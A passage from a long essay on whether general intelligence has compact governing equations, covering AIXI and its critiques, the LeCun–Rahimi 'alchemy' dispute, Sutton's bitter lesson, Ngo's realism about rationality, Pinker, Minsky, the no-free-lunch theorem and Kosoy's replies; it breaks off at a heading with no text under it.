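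- For planning, their agent samples promising futures and doesn't check them all. They adapted this from Monte Carlo tree search, which had recently done well in computer Go.

The same agent learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and Kuhn poker (a very simple form of poker) by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter wrote that results like these were finally ending the criticism that AIXI was only a theory.

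AIXI deserves some of the credit because it identified the two things that Veness and colleagues had to approximate. They also proved that their kind of agent predicts well if its collection of models includes a good model of the world. But the theory didn't include a way to find a collection that was both rich enough and practical to compute, and they took their methods from data compression and computer Go. They themselves describe AIXI as a standard of optimal behaviour, like the minimax principle in decision theory, and "by no means an algorithmic solution".

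Hutter hoped in 2012 that a variant of this agent would learn hundreds of arcade games from the 1980s. Within a few years, deep neural networks, rather than variants of this agent, had learned dozens of these games from scratch.

### How much depends on the universal machine

So far the trouble has been cost. Other critics doubt that AIXI would deserve to be called ideal even if computing were free.

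The length of a program depends on the language it's in, so AIXI's weights depend on the choice of universal machine. For pure prediction, a bad choice does limited harm. If it takes 5,000 bits to write a translator from one machine's language to another's, switching machines raises the limit on the learner's mistakes by at most about 5,000. AIXI has no such guarantee, as Leike and Hutter show with what they call a dogmatic prior.

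For any computable rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing", we can choose a universal machine that favors a world that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. In one version of the construction, the agent gives this world a probability of about 99 percent. Breaking the rule is then worth at most 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the agent obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. While it obeys, the punishing world looks exactly like the normal one, so the agent never finds out whether the punishment is real, and the 99 percent never changes.

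Two people with different priors about a coin will end up agreeing if they see enough tosses. But the evidence AIXI sees depends on its own actions, and a dogmatic prior keeps it from taking the actions that would correct that prior.

A dogmatic AIXI can do worse than random guessing. Suppose it earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the rule its prior commits it to gets only every third bit right. It sticks to the rule and scores one third, while random guessing would score one half. The Legg–Hutter measure also depends on the choice of universal machine. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some universal machine, and an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on another.

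Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth would still do better on Earth, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Hutter reasonably answers that you could show AIXI the relevant knowledge in its first few cycles, leaving it much less to learn. But Pareto optimality turned out to be no reason to prefer AIXI, because Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy, some possible environment rewards it and punishes its rivals.

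A defender might reply that these universal machines are contrived, and that we should use a natural one. We could require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and some ordinary programming language. This would probably rule out dogmas about complicated rules, but it would do much less to rule out dogmas about simple ones. In the example above, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The number of extra bits needed in the other direction depends mostly on the length of the rule's description, which is very short for "do nothing". Someone would also have to choose the ordinary language. Leike and Hutter mention that Markus Müller tried to find natural machines mathematically, but failed because the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

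Another reply is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp whose average performance approaches the best possible, whichever universal machine it uses. To achieve this, it sometimes has to try actions to which it assigns a high probability of disaster. The guarantee also covers only how well the agent does from the situation it is in, so an agent that falls into a trap it can't escape still satisfies it, as long as it then does as well as possible there.

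Every Bayesian learner depends on its prior, but this matters especially for AIXI because Hutter called it complete in 2012 on the grounds that, unlike Bayesian statistics, it didn't leave the prior open. That claim no longer looks tenable. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) was more careful, and made the claim of a universal optimal agent conditional on whether the optimality theorems for prediction would carry over to agents that act. They don't carry over in one important respect, because optimality for agents that act depends on the choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter themselves conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

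### An agent outside its world

AIXI models the world as a program that receives AIXI's actions and returns observations and rewards. AIXI's computation happens outside that program, whereas real agents are part of the world they reason about. Researchers call such agents embedded agents.

Hutter noted in 2003 that this is also a practical problem, because a robot might work perfectly until its battery was nearly empty and then stop for good, with too little time to learn about batteries. He concluded that a robot needs some built-in abilities to survive, as animals do.

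A deeper problem is that AIXI considers only worlds that a program can at least approximate in a certain way, and AIXI itself is too hard to compute to be part of any of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if AIXI's surroundings contain another AIXI, the true world isn't among its hypotheses. The guarantees about learning assume that it is, so they don't apply in this case. This is a serious gap in a theory of general intelligence, since people spend much of their lives dealing with others who are about as clever as they are.

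Two real machines of equal power face a similar problem, even though programs can compute what such machines do. Neither has time to simulate the other in full and still decide what to do.

AIXI's defenders mostly accept this objection and are working on repairs. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to turn the usual complaints into theorems. They focus on a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions and perceptions together, as parts of one history, and they assess how far such variants have come towards a theory of embedded agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers a framework for worlds with several learners.

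### A rival equation

AIXI has competitors for the title of the equation of intelligence. One became well known in 2013, when Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed that intelligent behaviour comes from a "causal entropic force", which pushes a system towards states that leave more futures open:

F = T · ∇S(X, τ)

S(X, τ) is the entropy of the paths the system could follow from state X in the next τ seconds. It roughly measures how many different futures are available. ∇S is the direction in which S increases fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. According to *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), this force made diverse systems behave in apparently intelligent ways.

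Kappen (2013), in *Comment: Causal entropic forces*, argues that the force is often zero. For example, somebody taking random steps on an endless plain has just as many routes ahead wherever they start, so no direction leads to more futures. Kappen shows that the force is also zero whenever time advances in steps and the random jolts are alike in every state. When time is continuous, he says, the force depends on a function that the proposal doesn't specify. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702*, is milder and calls a central claim about the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

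Even if the mathematics were repaired, the equation would be a weaker candidate than AIXI. It takes how the system moves as given, so it leaves out learning. It also has no place for a goal beyond keeping options open, such as winning at chess, where a player is right to deliver checkmate even though it gives up every later move in the game.

### Which kind of theory AIXI is

AIXI is a theory of how an ideal agent should act once somebody has chosen a universal Turing machine, a reward and a lifetime. It assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power and is not part of the environment it acts on.

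AIXI is a formal theory of general learning and choice, as Hutter and his allies say. It covers far more than a single task like chess, and mathematicians can prove things about it, including its flaws. It is impossible to run, but that doesn't disqualify it as a theory. So if "the equations of general intelligence" can mean a theory of the ideal, AIXI is a good counterexample to premise 1. People have known the equation since 2000, but that wasn't enough to build a working AGI.

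The critics are right that AIXI isn't *the* theory of intelligence. Much of what people admire in a clever person is knowing what to ignore and when to stop thinking. AIXI never has to do either, because it has unlimited computing time. The theory also depends on the choice of universal machine, and under some choices it ranks doing nothing near the top, so its one-line definition isn't enough to determine who is intelligent.

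AIXI gives little support to premise 2. Hutter himself expects any model of human intelligence to be messy. In 2003 he raised the possibility that evolution had used its enormous computing power to store something in our genes that guides our reasoning and that no short, efficient program could rediscover. If so, he wrote, any simple formal definition of AI would still lack the important part.

A defender of the original argument can therefore keep it by asking for more than AIXI provides. They could say that the real equations must work with limited computation, as AIXItl does, but without the factor of 2^l. Hutter thought that removing this factor while keeping the agent universal would almost certainly be very difficult. Anyone who did so, with an agent that needed only a reasonable amount of computation, would have the theory of design that premise 1 needs.

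## The view that working machines come first and theory follows

Hutter wrote an equation first, and other people looked for a machine that could approximate it. Yann LeCun, who did much of the early work on neural networks and led AI research at Facebook, thinks technology usually develops in the opposite order. He said so in December 2017, in a public argument with Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google.

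### The alchemy dispute

Rahimi and Benjamin Recht had won an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper that had remained influential. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* reports that he credited alchemists with discovering metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, but they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought machine learning researchers were in a similar position, with real successes but little idea of why their methods worked.

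LeCun replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering artefacts, such as the telescope, the steam engine and the computer, have almost always preceded the theory that explains them. He said this happens because theorists, left to themselves, study simple phenomena and have no incentive to take on a complex one until it has practical importance.

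If theories arrive only after the machines they explain, then anyone who has a theory of general intelligence probably already has the machine, which is premise 1 of the original argument. The premise would be true because the machine came first, not because the theory helped anyone build it. LeCun says "almost always", so his rule allows exceptions, and AIXI is one if a theory of the ideal counts. Someone who accepts the rule can agree that nobody knows the equations and still think it would be a mistake to wait for them.

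LeCun also called Rahimi's attitude dangerous, because he thought it had already held the field back once. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, and researchers call the error it reduces the loss. LeCun (2018), in *Deep Learning*, a set of lecture slides, compares this to walking down a mountain in fog. You can't see the village in the valley, so you keep stepping in the steepest downhill direction. For a single weight w, each step is

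new w = old w − η × (slope of the loss at the old w)

where η sets the size of the step. If the loss is (w − 3)², the landscape is a single bowl, and small enough steps lead to the bottom from any starting point. Now suppose the loss is w⁴ − 4w² + w + 6, which has two valleys. Starting from w = 1, the steps lead to a loss of about 3.4. Starting from w = −1, they lead to a loss of about 0.6, and a learner in the worse valley has no way to tell that a better one exists.

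Mathematicians can prove that training succeeds when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so nobody could offer the same guarantee for them. LeCun says researchers therefore abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, and turned to methods they could prove things about. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. The methods he mocked included "1957-style random feature methods", a dig at Rahimi and Recht, whose prizewinning paper was about random features.

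LeCun had been on the losing side in those years, and slow hardware was probably part of the reason, along with the missing proofs. According to Harvard Magazine's *Neural-Network Pioneer Yann LeCun on AI and Physics* (2019), most poorly funded labs avoided unusually big networks because training took months or years, until a graduate student used a special kind of chip to cut the time to less than a week. But his warning still applies to anyone who would reject a method that works merely because nobody can prove that it will.

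### What Rahimi was asking for

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help" and that the real problem was teaching. He said researchers mystified newcomers by talking about models as a whole. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let people share what they had learned. He also agreed that alchemical approaches were important because they speed people up and fix immediate problems.

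Recht (2017), speaking for both prizewinners in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, puts even less weight on theory. He writes that the most important part of rigor is better empiricism, meaning controlled experiments like a physicist's rather than "trying things until they work". For example, practitioners adjust the design of a network until gradient descent can train it. If someone then switches to a method that reduces the training error faster, the network may do worse on new data. Recht thinks this is because people have selected designs that suit gradient descent, not because gradient descent is especially good for learning.

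An experiment that changes one thing at a time could help to tell these explanations apart without a theorem. Rahimi and several colleagues later proposed such experiments. According to *Google AI Expert*, a news article about their proposals, they wanted researchers to delete parts of an algorithm one at a time and check whether it still worked.

Little of the dispute remains after these clarifications. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blog post from the same week, calls LeCun's points about engineering important but says he was arguing against things Rahimi hadn't said. Yiran Chen of Duke University, whom Synced quotes, also thought the two positions were compatible. Rahimi wanted better explanations of deep learning, and LeCun was saying that it could solve problems without them. That seems right. Deutsch, however, thinks builders must understand intelligence first, so the history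 LeCun cites is a better reply to him than to Rahimi.

The remaining disagreement was about whether simple theorems about neural networks exist. LeCun accepted the point about teaching but warned that they might not, just as nobody has analytical solutions to the three-body problem or the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Newton's laws specify exactly how three stars pull on one another, but no simple general formula gives their positions a million years from now, so astronomers have to calculate the motion step by step.

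If he is right, knowing the equations may explain much less than the original argument assumes. The rule for changing w is already an exact equation of learning, and with a slope for each weight, it applies to a network with billions of weights. But someone who knows this equation usually still has to train the network to find out what it will be able to do.

Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* replies to LeCun's car-keys analogy. It concedes that he is right if the goal is practical, but argues that for theorists who want to understand the terrain, it makes sense to start where they can see and work outwards.

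LeCun also wants that understanding. In a 2016 lecture, he said that copying biology without understanding the underlying principles was "doomed to failure". Aerodynamics had shown that airplanes don't need feathers or flapping wings, and he asked what the equivalent of aerodynamics would be for intelligence. In his workshop abstract in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* (2019), he called trial and error a legitimate but inefficient way to investigate. He wrote that a theory would greatly accelerate progress, and that the challenge was to develop a thermodynamics of learning and intelligence. He also warned that general theories have limited practical implications. Thermodynamics limits how efficient any heat engine can be but doesn't provide a design for one, and a thermodynamics of intelligence might be equally unhelpful to someone trying to build an AGI.

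### Whether earlier engineers knew more

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a machine ethicist, thinks LeCun's comparison with earlier technology fails. He told VentureBeat in 2023 that engineers used to build on natural science, so they understood the underlying mechanisms. In his example, someone who designs a dam knows from theory what it will take to block a stream or river of any size. Large language models, he said, are "bigger than we know how to scientifically investigate".

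LeCun had apparently already responded to Gilbert's earlier use of the word "alchemy", posting that it was funny how people who think theory has magical properties dismiss real engineering and empirical science. He doesn't appear to have answered the point about dams, but his likely answer can be inferred from what he told a Harvard audience. Gilbert includes the telescope among the devices that rested on science, whereas LeCun said that Galileo used one long before scientists understood optics.

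He could add that engineers understand the parts of a neural network. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total. Calculus shows how a small change in each weight would affect the output. Engineers don't understand how billions of these parts behave together, but they faced the same kind of question about the materials in many older technologies.

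This answer addresses the parts but not Gilbert's point about size. A dam builder can work out in advance what a bigger dam will do. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said in May 2023 that his team hadn't built ChatGPT itself but "a process which builds the thing", and that people could study the mysterious result for years. He also compared the process to alchemy, apparently with approval. Gilbert may therefore be right that the builders of language models know less about their product than dam builders do, but that doesn't mean they can't build it.

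### The bitter lesson

LeCun's claim is about when theory is developed. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, addresses what kind of theory is worth building into a machine. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human insight by a large margin.

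His explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same money buys 32 times as much after a decade. But computing power hardly changes during a single project, so researchers who want results within that time add their own knowledge of the problem. This helps at first but later gets in the way, because the added knowledge makes a method more complicated and less able to use additional computing power.

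Sutton tells the same story about four fields:

- In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game.
- In Go, the same thing happened about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.
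- In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by people.

McCarthy had complained that chess programs substituted computation for understanding. Sutton thinks the people who said such things in 1997 were bad losers.

If Sutton is right, a true theory of human thought could still be a poor guide to building AGI. Even if psychologists worked out exactly how people represent space, objects and other minds, Sutton would advise engineers not to build any of it in. He thinks the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", because the world is, and that engineers should supply only the methods a machine needs to discover them for itself.

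That advice leaves plenty of room for theory, as long as the theory is about search and learning. Deutsch could accept Sutton's aim of machines that "can discover like we can", though he would deny that anyone knows how to make them. AIXI fits the advice, since it consists almost entirely of learning and search. But Sutton adds that the methods must be able to find good approximations, and AIXI's equation doesn't explain how to find them.

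A general method can fail badly even when it has more computation. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation in the journal *Daedalus*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss the General Problem Solver, a program from the 1950s. Its inventors thought it could solve any problem whose answers it could check, by searching for an answer that passed. They hadn't realised that such a search is usually intractable, even for easily stated problems such as finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The program had the generality Sutton recommends, but more computation would barely have helped it. So the bitter lesson is good advice about what kind of method to look for, but it doesn't identify those methods in advance.

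The winning methods have also used some human insight. Sutton says that modern vision systems use only convolution and certain invariances. Convolution applies the same small filter all over an image. According to Harvard Magazine, LeCun developed networks based on it after noticing that neighboring pixels tend to be alike. That is knowledge about images, though there is little of it and it applies to nearly every picture. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, thinks language models have made Sutton's lesson truer than Sutton would have dared to imagine, but he still wants to know its limits.

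### What LeCun thinks is missing now

In the Daedalus conversation, LeCun says AI researchers first need "a few conceptual breakthroughs" and can't just keep enlarging today's language models. He says many people in the field believe they already have the right approach and only need to scale it up.

He wants machines to have a world model, which predicts what will happen if the machine takes a particular action:

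next state = f(present state, action)

A machine with a good f could plan. Given a goal state, it would try out sequences of actions in the model and pick one whose predicted result comes close to that state. LeCun says a pure language model doesn't search in this way. He grants that some newer systems generate many answers and select the best, but he calls this a very primitive form of search and thinks searching through words is a mistake anyway.

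The difficulty is deciding what a state should include. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is fairly small. Video is much harder because even a black-and-white frame of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible versions, or about 10^3,010, and most of the detail is unpredictable. Physicists solve the same problem for a gas by ignoring the individual molecules and predicting pressure from temperature and volume. LeCun wants machines to learn which details to ignore.

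His proposed design, JEPA, trains two networks together. An encoder turns the input into a shorter, more abstract description, and a predictor works out the missing or future part of that description without filling in every pixel. The main difficulty in training is preventing the encoder from giving every input the same description, which would make every prediction correct but useless.

LeCun calls the remaining problem scientific and says more engineering resources won't solve it. That sounds closer to Deutsch's view than LeCun's 2017 reply did, but LeCun isn't waiting for the equations of intelligence. In an earlier interview, *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, he compared present methods to a ladder that will never reach the moon, and said he could offer the basic principles of a rocket but not the details. "Predict an abstract description" is such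 a principle. It suggests what to try, and researchers have to build it to see whether it works. He also disagrees with Deutsch about what the missing idea is, since his 2018 slides describe prediction as the essence of intelligence.

He also does not expect a theory of completely general intelligence. He believes such intelligence cannot exist, because any learner can learn only a small share of all possible tasks efficiently, and he considers human intelligence very specialised. He objects mostly to the word "general". He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, which would satisfy the usual definition of AGI.

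LeCun's past forecasts are a reason for caution about his present view that language models won't be enough. In 2018 he listed "smart" chatbots among the things deep learning couldn't yet provide. He correctly expected the next advance to come from self-supervised learning, in which a machine learns by predicting parts of its own data. But he had been working on video, and he told Manyika he was surprised that such simple prediction worked so well for text. He learned this from systems that other people had built, which fits his account of technology. His present view could be wrong in the same way. He also has a stake in it as executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company named after the advanced machine intelligence he hopes to create.

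## The view that intelligence has no compact theory

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that intelligence may not have a short theory. If it doesn't, nobody knows the equations of general intelligence because there are none. LeCun and Deutsch both expect a fairly short answer. LeCun hopes for a theory of intelligence comparable to thermodynamics, and Deutsch thinks a single idea may be all that is missing.

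### Momentum and fitness

Ngo compared intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can calculate with it and prove things about it. Fitness is roughly the number of descendants an organism can expect to leave. It is central to biology, but biologists can't write a simple equation for a beetle's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Thick armour might protect the beetle from birds in one wood but cause it to starve in another, where it has to fly a long way for food. A full answer would depend on the details of the beetle's genes, body and surroundings, so Ngo didn't expect further research to produce a short formula.

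Ngo called the mindset that intelligence resembles momentum "realism about rationality". People with this mindset find it natural that a simple and powerful theory should describe intelligence, and that a given body of evidence should support one objectively correct degree of belief, even for a thinker with limited computing power. Ngo leaned against this view because human and animal intelligence is messy, and so are neural networks, the closest copy of it anyone has built.

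He didn't count AIXI as a simple and powerful theory, for the same reason he didn't count physics as a simple and powerful description of biology. The laws of physics cover everything a beetle does, but someone who knew only those laws would know almost nothing about beetles. AIXI is similarly broad but offers little help to a thinker with limited time.

People can do things that evolution never prepared them for, which is some evidence against Ngo's view. Byrnes took it as a sign that intelligence has a simple core, and Ngo granted that it gave realism some support. But animals can also do well in places where they didn't evolve, as rabbits did in Australia, and we don't conclude from this that fitness has a simple formula.

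*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, explains that its title begins with "something like" because people disagree even about what the disagreement is. Ngo later tried to clear this up by separating the question of how lawlike the best description of intelligence in practice will be from the question of whether perfect intelligence is well defined. He kept the name "realism about rationality" for the view that perfect intelligence is well defined.

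A subject can have a simple theory without a well-defined ideal, or a well-defined ideal without a simple theory. Voltage, current and resistance obey a simple law, but "perfect electricity" doesn't mean anything. Perfect play in chess has an exact definition, but a grandmaster may find moves through a jumble of habits and memories. Ngo doubted that perfect fitness made sense, because it is unclear whether a perfectly fit organism would live forever or have infinitely many children. He suspected that perfect rationality had the same problem, and therefore thought researchers should study how intelligence works in actual systems rather than start from the ideal.

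The question about laws matters more to the original argument. A perfect standard can be of little help to a builder, as in chess. A theory of design is possible only if limited, realistic intelligence follows laws that engineers can use.

Ngo now says he endorses something very close to the realism he once criticised. He is looking for a theory of intelligent agency that works at every scale, in which each agent is a coalition of smaller ones. His old argument still needs an answer, though, and others have made stronger claims than he did.

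### As many intelligences as goals

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks "general intelligence" is a meaningless concept, and he makes his case in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, published by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022). Pinker defines intelligence as something like the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball tactic is clever, for example, depends on whether the team wants to win or to lose on purpose, and on whether it plays by professional or college rules. No goal is intelligent in itself, so goals have to come from outside, and no physical system knows every law of the world it inhabits. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expects no wonder algorithm, "just better and better gadgets", such as a good translator or a machine that empties the dishwasher.

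Pinker accepts that IQ tests measure real differences between people, but he doesn't think they reveal a general mechanism. He compares the general factor in IQ scores to a consumer magazine's overall rating of a car. Cars with powerful engines tend to have good sound systems too, so a single rating is possible, but it doesn't explain how an engine works.

His conclusion doesn't follow from his definition. Different goals need different answers, but one mechanism might find them all, as a pocket calculator uses one method to multiply any two numbers. Legg and Hutter turned nearly the same definition into a single score. Pinker overlooked their work when he wrote that no logician had ever outlined an ideal of general intelligence, though he could fairly object that their score depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine.

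Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence either, but he offered the example of a computer that simulates Einstein's brain a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics known in 1904, he said, it would discover special relativity in a few hours. Pinker replied that Einstein wasn't brilliant at everything, and that a thousandfold speed-up hardly matters when searching exponentially many theories. Aaronson answered that the simulation would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts. He seems right that such a machine would outthink people, but the example doesn't support a compact theory, because the simulated brain would be as messy as the original.

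Aaronson gives a better reply in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. One short idea, a machine that can follow any program, accounts for a device that can send messages, play music, keep a calendar and do difficult calculations. He imagines somebody in the 19th century hearing about such a device, who might reasonably ask why a single invention should do such unrelated things.

Pinker could answer that people still had to write a separate program for each task, and that these programs are the gadgets. This answer is weaker now than in 2022, when he wrote that nobody used the language model GPT-3 to answer email or write an article except to show off. People now use its successors for both, and for programming.

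*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, not a single unified capacity. It predicts that AI systems will be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others. A system with such uneven abilities could still be powerful. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* responds to the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. It argues that a superintelligence would only have to outperform us, not resemble us or be unlimited.

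### A mind with many methods

Marvin Minsky, who helped write the Dartmouth proposal, also rejected the search for one principle. In *Logical vs. Analogical* (Minsky, 1990), he complained that AI researchers wanted to copy physics by explaining intelligence with as few assumptions as possible. He thought they should copy biology instead, because the brain relies on thousands of specialised subsystems that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Patrick Winston wrote in an introduction to the essay that nothing unifies AI as Maxwell's equations unify electromagnetism.

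Minsky's example is the sentence "Mary gave Jack the book". Someone who hears it may picture the scene, recall how giving usually goes, and guess at Mary's motives, all without noticing. He thought these processes needed different ways of representing knowledge, and that a mind with only one way would have nothing to fall back on when that one failed.

In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky asks what magical trick makes us intelligent and answers, "The trick is that there is no trick." According to Scientific American's *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)*, he thought the brain had more or less solved the problem of organising methods that each fail quite often. *Examining the Society of Mind* confirms that he wasn't looking for a unifying mathematical theory.

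Some of Minsky's predictions now look wrong. He thought networks with little built-in structure were poor at reasoning and at parsing sentences, and that they would need help from other kinds of program. Language models reason and parse sentences fairly well, and nobody designed a separate part for each job.

He may still be right about what is inside them, because training could produce thousands of specialised mechanisms in a network even if the rule for adjusting the weights fits on one line. Sutton, who wants engineers to build in only general methods, also thinks the contents of minds are hopelessly complex. Natural selection also works by a short rule, and it produces organisms as complex as beetles. So a theory of how minds learn could be compact even if no finished mind has a compact description.

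Minsky also noticed that no learner is neutral. He wrote that even a network with hardly any structure has a built-in assumption about which things are similar. A theorem shows why some such assumption is unavoidable.

### No free lunch

Suppose there are eight kinds of mushroom, and each is either safe or poisonous. You know the answer for six of them and have to guess the other two. All four possibilities for those two fit what you know. The table shows how many correct answers two different guesses would get in each case.

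| The truth about the last two | You guess safe, safe | You guess safe, poisonous |
|---|---|---|
| safe, safe | 2 | 1 |
| safe, poisonous | 1 | 2 |
| poisonous, safe | 1 | 0 |
| poisonous, poisonous | 0 | 1 |
| Total out of 8 | 4 | 4 |

The remaining two guesses also total 4. If all four cases are equally likely, any guess is right half the time on average, so a botanist does no better than a coin flip. This is the no-free-lunch theorem, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s.

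Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a general version by counting. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, the number of ways to label everything that fit the data is

k^(n−m)

With two possible labels and eight inputs, six of them already seen, there are 2^(8−6) = 4 ways to label the unseen inputs. With k possible labels, each unseen input has each label in exactly 1/k of the ways, so no learner can beat a success rate of 1/k on average. Every learner also has the same distribution of successes across the possible outcomes. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) works through a case with three predictions and eight possible outcomes. Every learner gets all three predictions right in one outcome, two right in three outcomes, one right in three, and none right in one.

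A learner can do better only if some cases are likelier than others and it favors the right ones. Suppose the last two mushrooms are both safe with probability 70 percent, and each of the other cases has probability 10 percent. Multiply each case's probability by the share of correct answers in that case, then add up the results. Guessing "safe, safe" scores

0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × ½ + 0.1 × ½ + 0.1 × 0 = 0.8

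while guessing "poisonous, poisonous" scores 0.2. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes this as alignment between the learner and the real world, and says that it determines how well the learner will generalise.

Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy version of evolution to show that experience alone can't teach us which cases are likelier. Each creature answers one question a day by following a fixed rule, and dies if it answers wrongly. If every possible rule is equally common at the start, the survivors of the first three days agree about the first three questions, but their answers to the fourth are spread evenly over all the options, so they survive the fourth day no more often than chance would predict. Learning which assumptions work is itself learning, so it needs assumptions too.

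Some people use the theorem to argue that general intelligence is impossible. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that any claim of general learning presupposes a particular distribution of tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) rejects definitions of AGI that require it to handle every computable task. The paper also explains LeCun's view that people are specialists. It argues that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is objectively bad at chess, because it isn't hard to write a program that beats him.

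Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but it mostly concerns what "general" means. A machine that could learn everything people can learn would still meet this report's definition of AGI, and a short theory might explain how it adapted so quickly.

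The main reply to the theorem is that the real world isn't a uniform mixture of possibilities. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that in a uniform mixture, tomorrow's sky would be as likely to be green as blue, even if people had seen a blue sky for 1,000 years. A learner that does badly on average over that mixture may do very well in the real world.

Someone still has to specify which worlds are more likely. Suppose an unknown rule maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, where all numbers are remainders after division by 19. Most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0, but the rule x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fits the same data and maps 0 to 9. Leaving every number unchanged seems simpler, and Solomonoff induction builds in that kind of preference. But it measures simplicity by program length, which depends on the programming language. As Ebtekar and colleagues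 admit, any preference can therefore count as a preference for simplicity in some language.

They propose to measure length relative to what the learner can already look up. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a computer with internet access can fetch it with one short command, so for that computer the play is nearly as accessible as a simple rule. They prove that another method can beat this version of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that the other method's code already contains extra information about the data. This version is still uncomputable, but they say there is preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it.

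The theorem therefore rules out only theories of intelligence that make no assumptions about the world. It allows a compact theory that makes a short assumption, such as "expect short programs."

### The whole space of minds

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety theorist, thought Ngo was looking for simplicity in the wrong place. In her view, a theory of intelligence should describe the whole space of minds, and it can be simple even if every mind is complicated. She compared it to a theory of planets. We expect a fairly simple theory to tell us which coastlines are possible and which are likely, but nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, because Africa is one arbitrary continent among all the continents on all the planets. A particular species, or a human brain, is likewise an arbitrary point in a huge space.

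This is a good answer to Ngo's argument from messy brains. Kosoy also argued that a simple theory has to exist because rationality is more fundamental than physics, since we use it to find the correct physics. That seems less convincing because, as Ngo pointed out, we can use mathematics to analyse tic-tac-toe, though mathematics is far more complicated.

They also disagreed about what such a theory would be good for. Ngo said that an abstract theory of evolution might show that predators make species evolve faster, but wouldn't help anyone build a better bird. Kosoy agreed that improving an existing bird would take a messy theory of birds. But she thought that making something like a bird from scratch might require a general theory of machines that maintain and copy themselves. Cars are complicated too, but their designers still benefit from mechanics and thermodynamics.

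Even so, Kosoy didn't expect the general theory to be a blueprint. She compared it to complexity theory, which studies how much more time and memory a problem takes to solve as it grows. A programmer can learn from complexity theory that a fast method is unlikely to exist, or that dividing the work among many processors might help, but still has to find the method. If Kosoy is right, people could know the general theory of intelligence and still have years of engineering left to do, so premise 1 would be false for her theory as well as for AIXI.

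One reader objected that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The method taught in schools for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. A more complicated method takes about n^2.8, and a much more complicated one about n^2.4. For n = 1,000, the first two take a billion steps and about 250 million, ignoring constant factors. Perhaps intelligence also gets more complicated as it gets better.

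Kosoy accepted that there might be no good compact algorithm for intelligence. In that case, there could be a series of ever better and more complicated algorithms, each very hard to find, and AGI would probably take much longer. But she thought a compact theory could still define intelligence and predict how much of it an algorithm of a given length and running time could have.

### Fitness has a theory too

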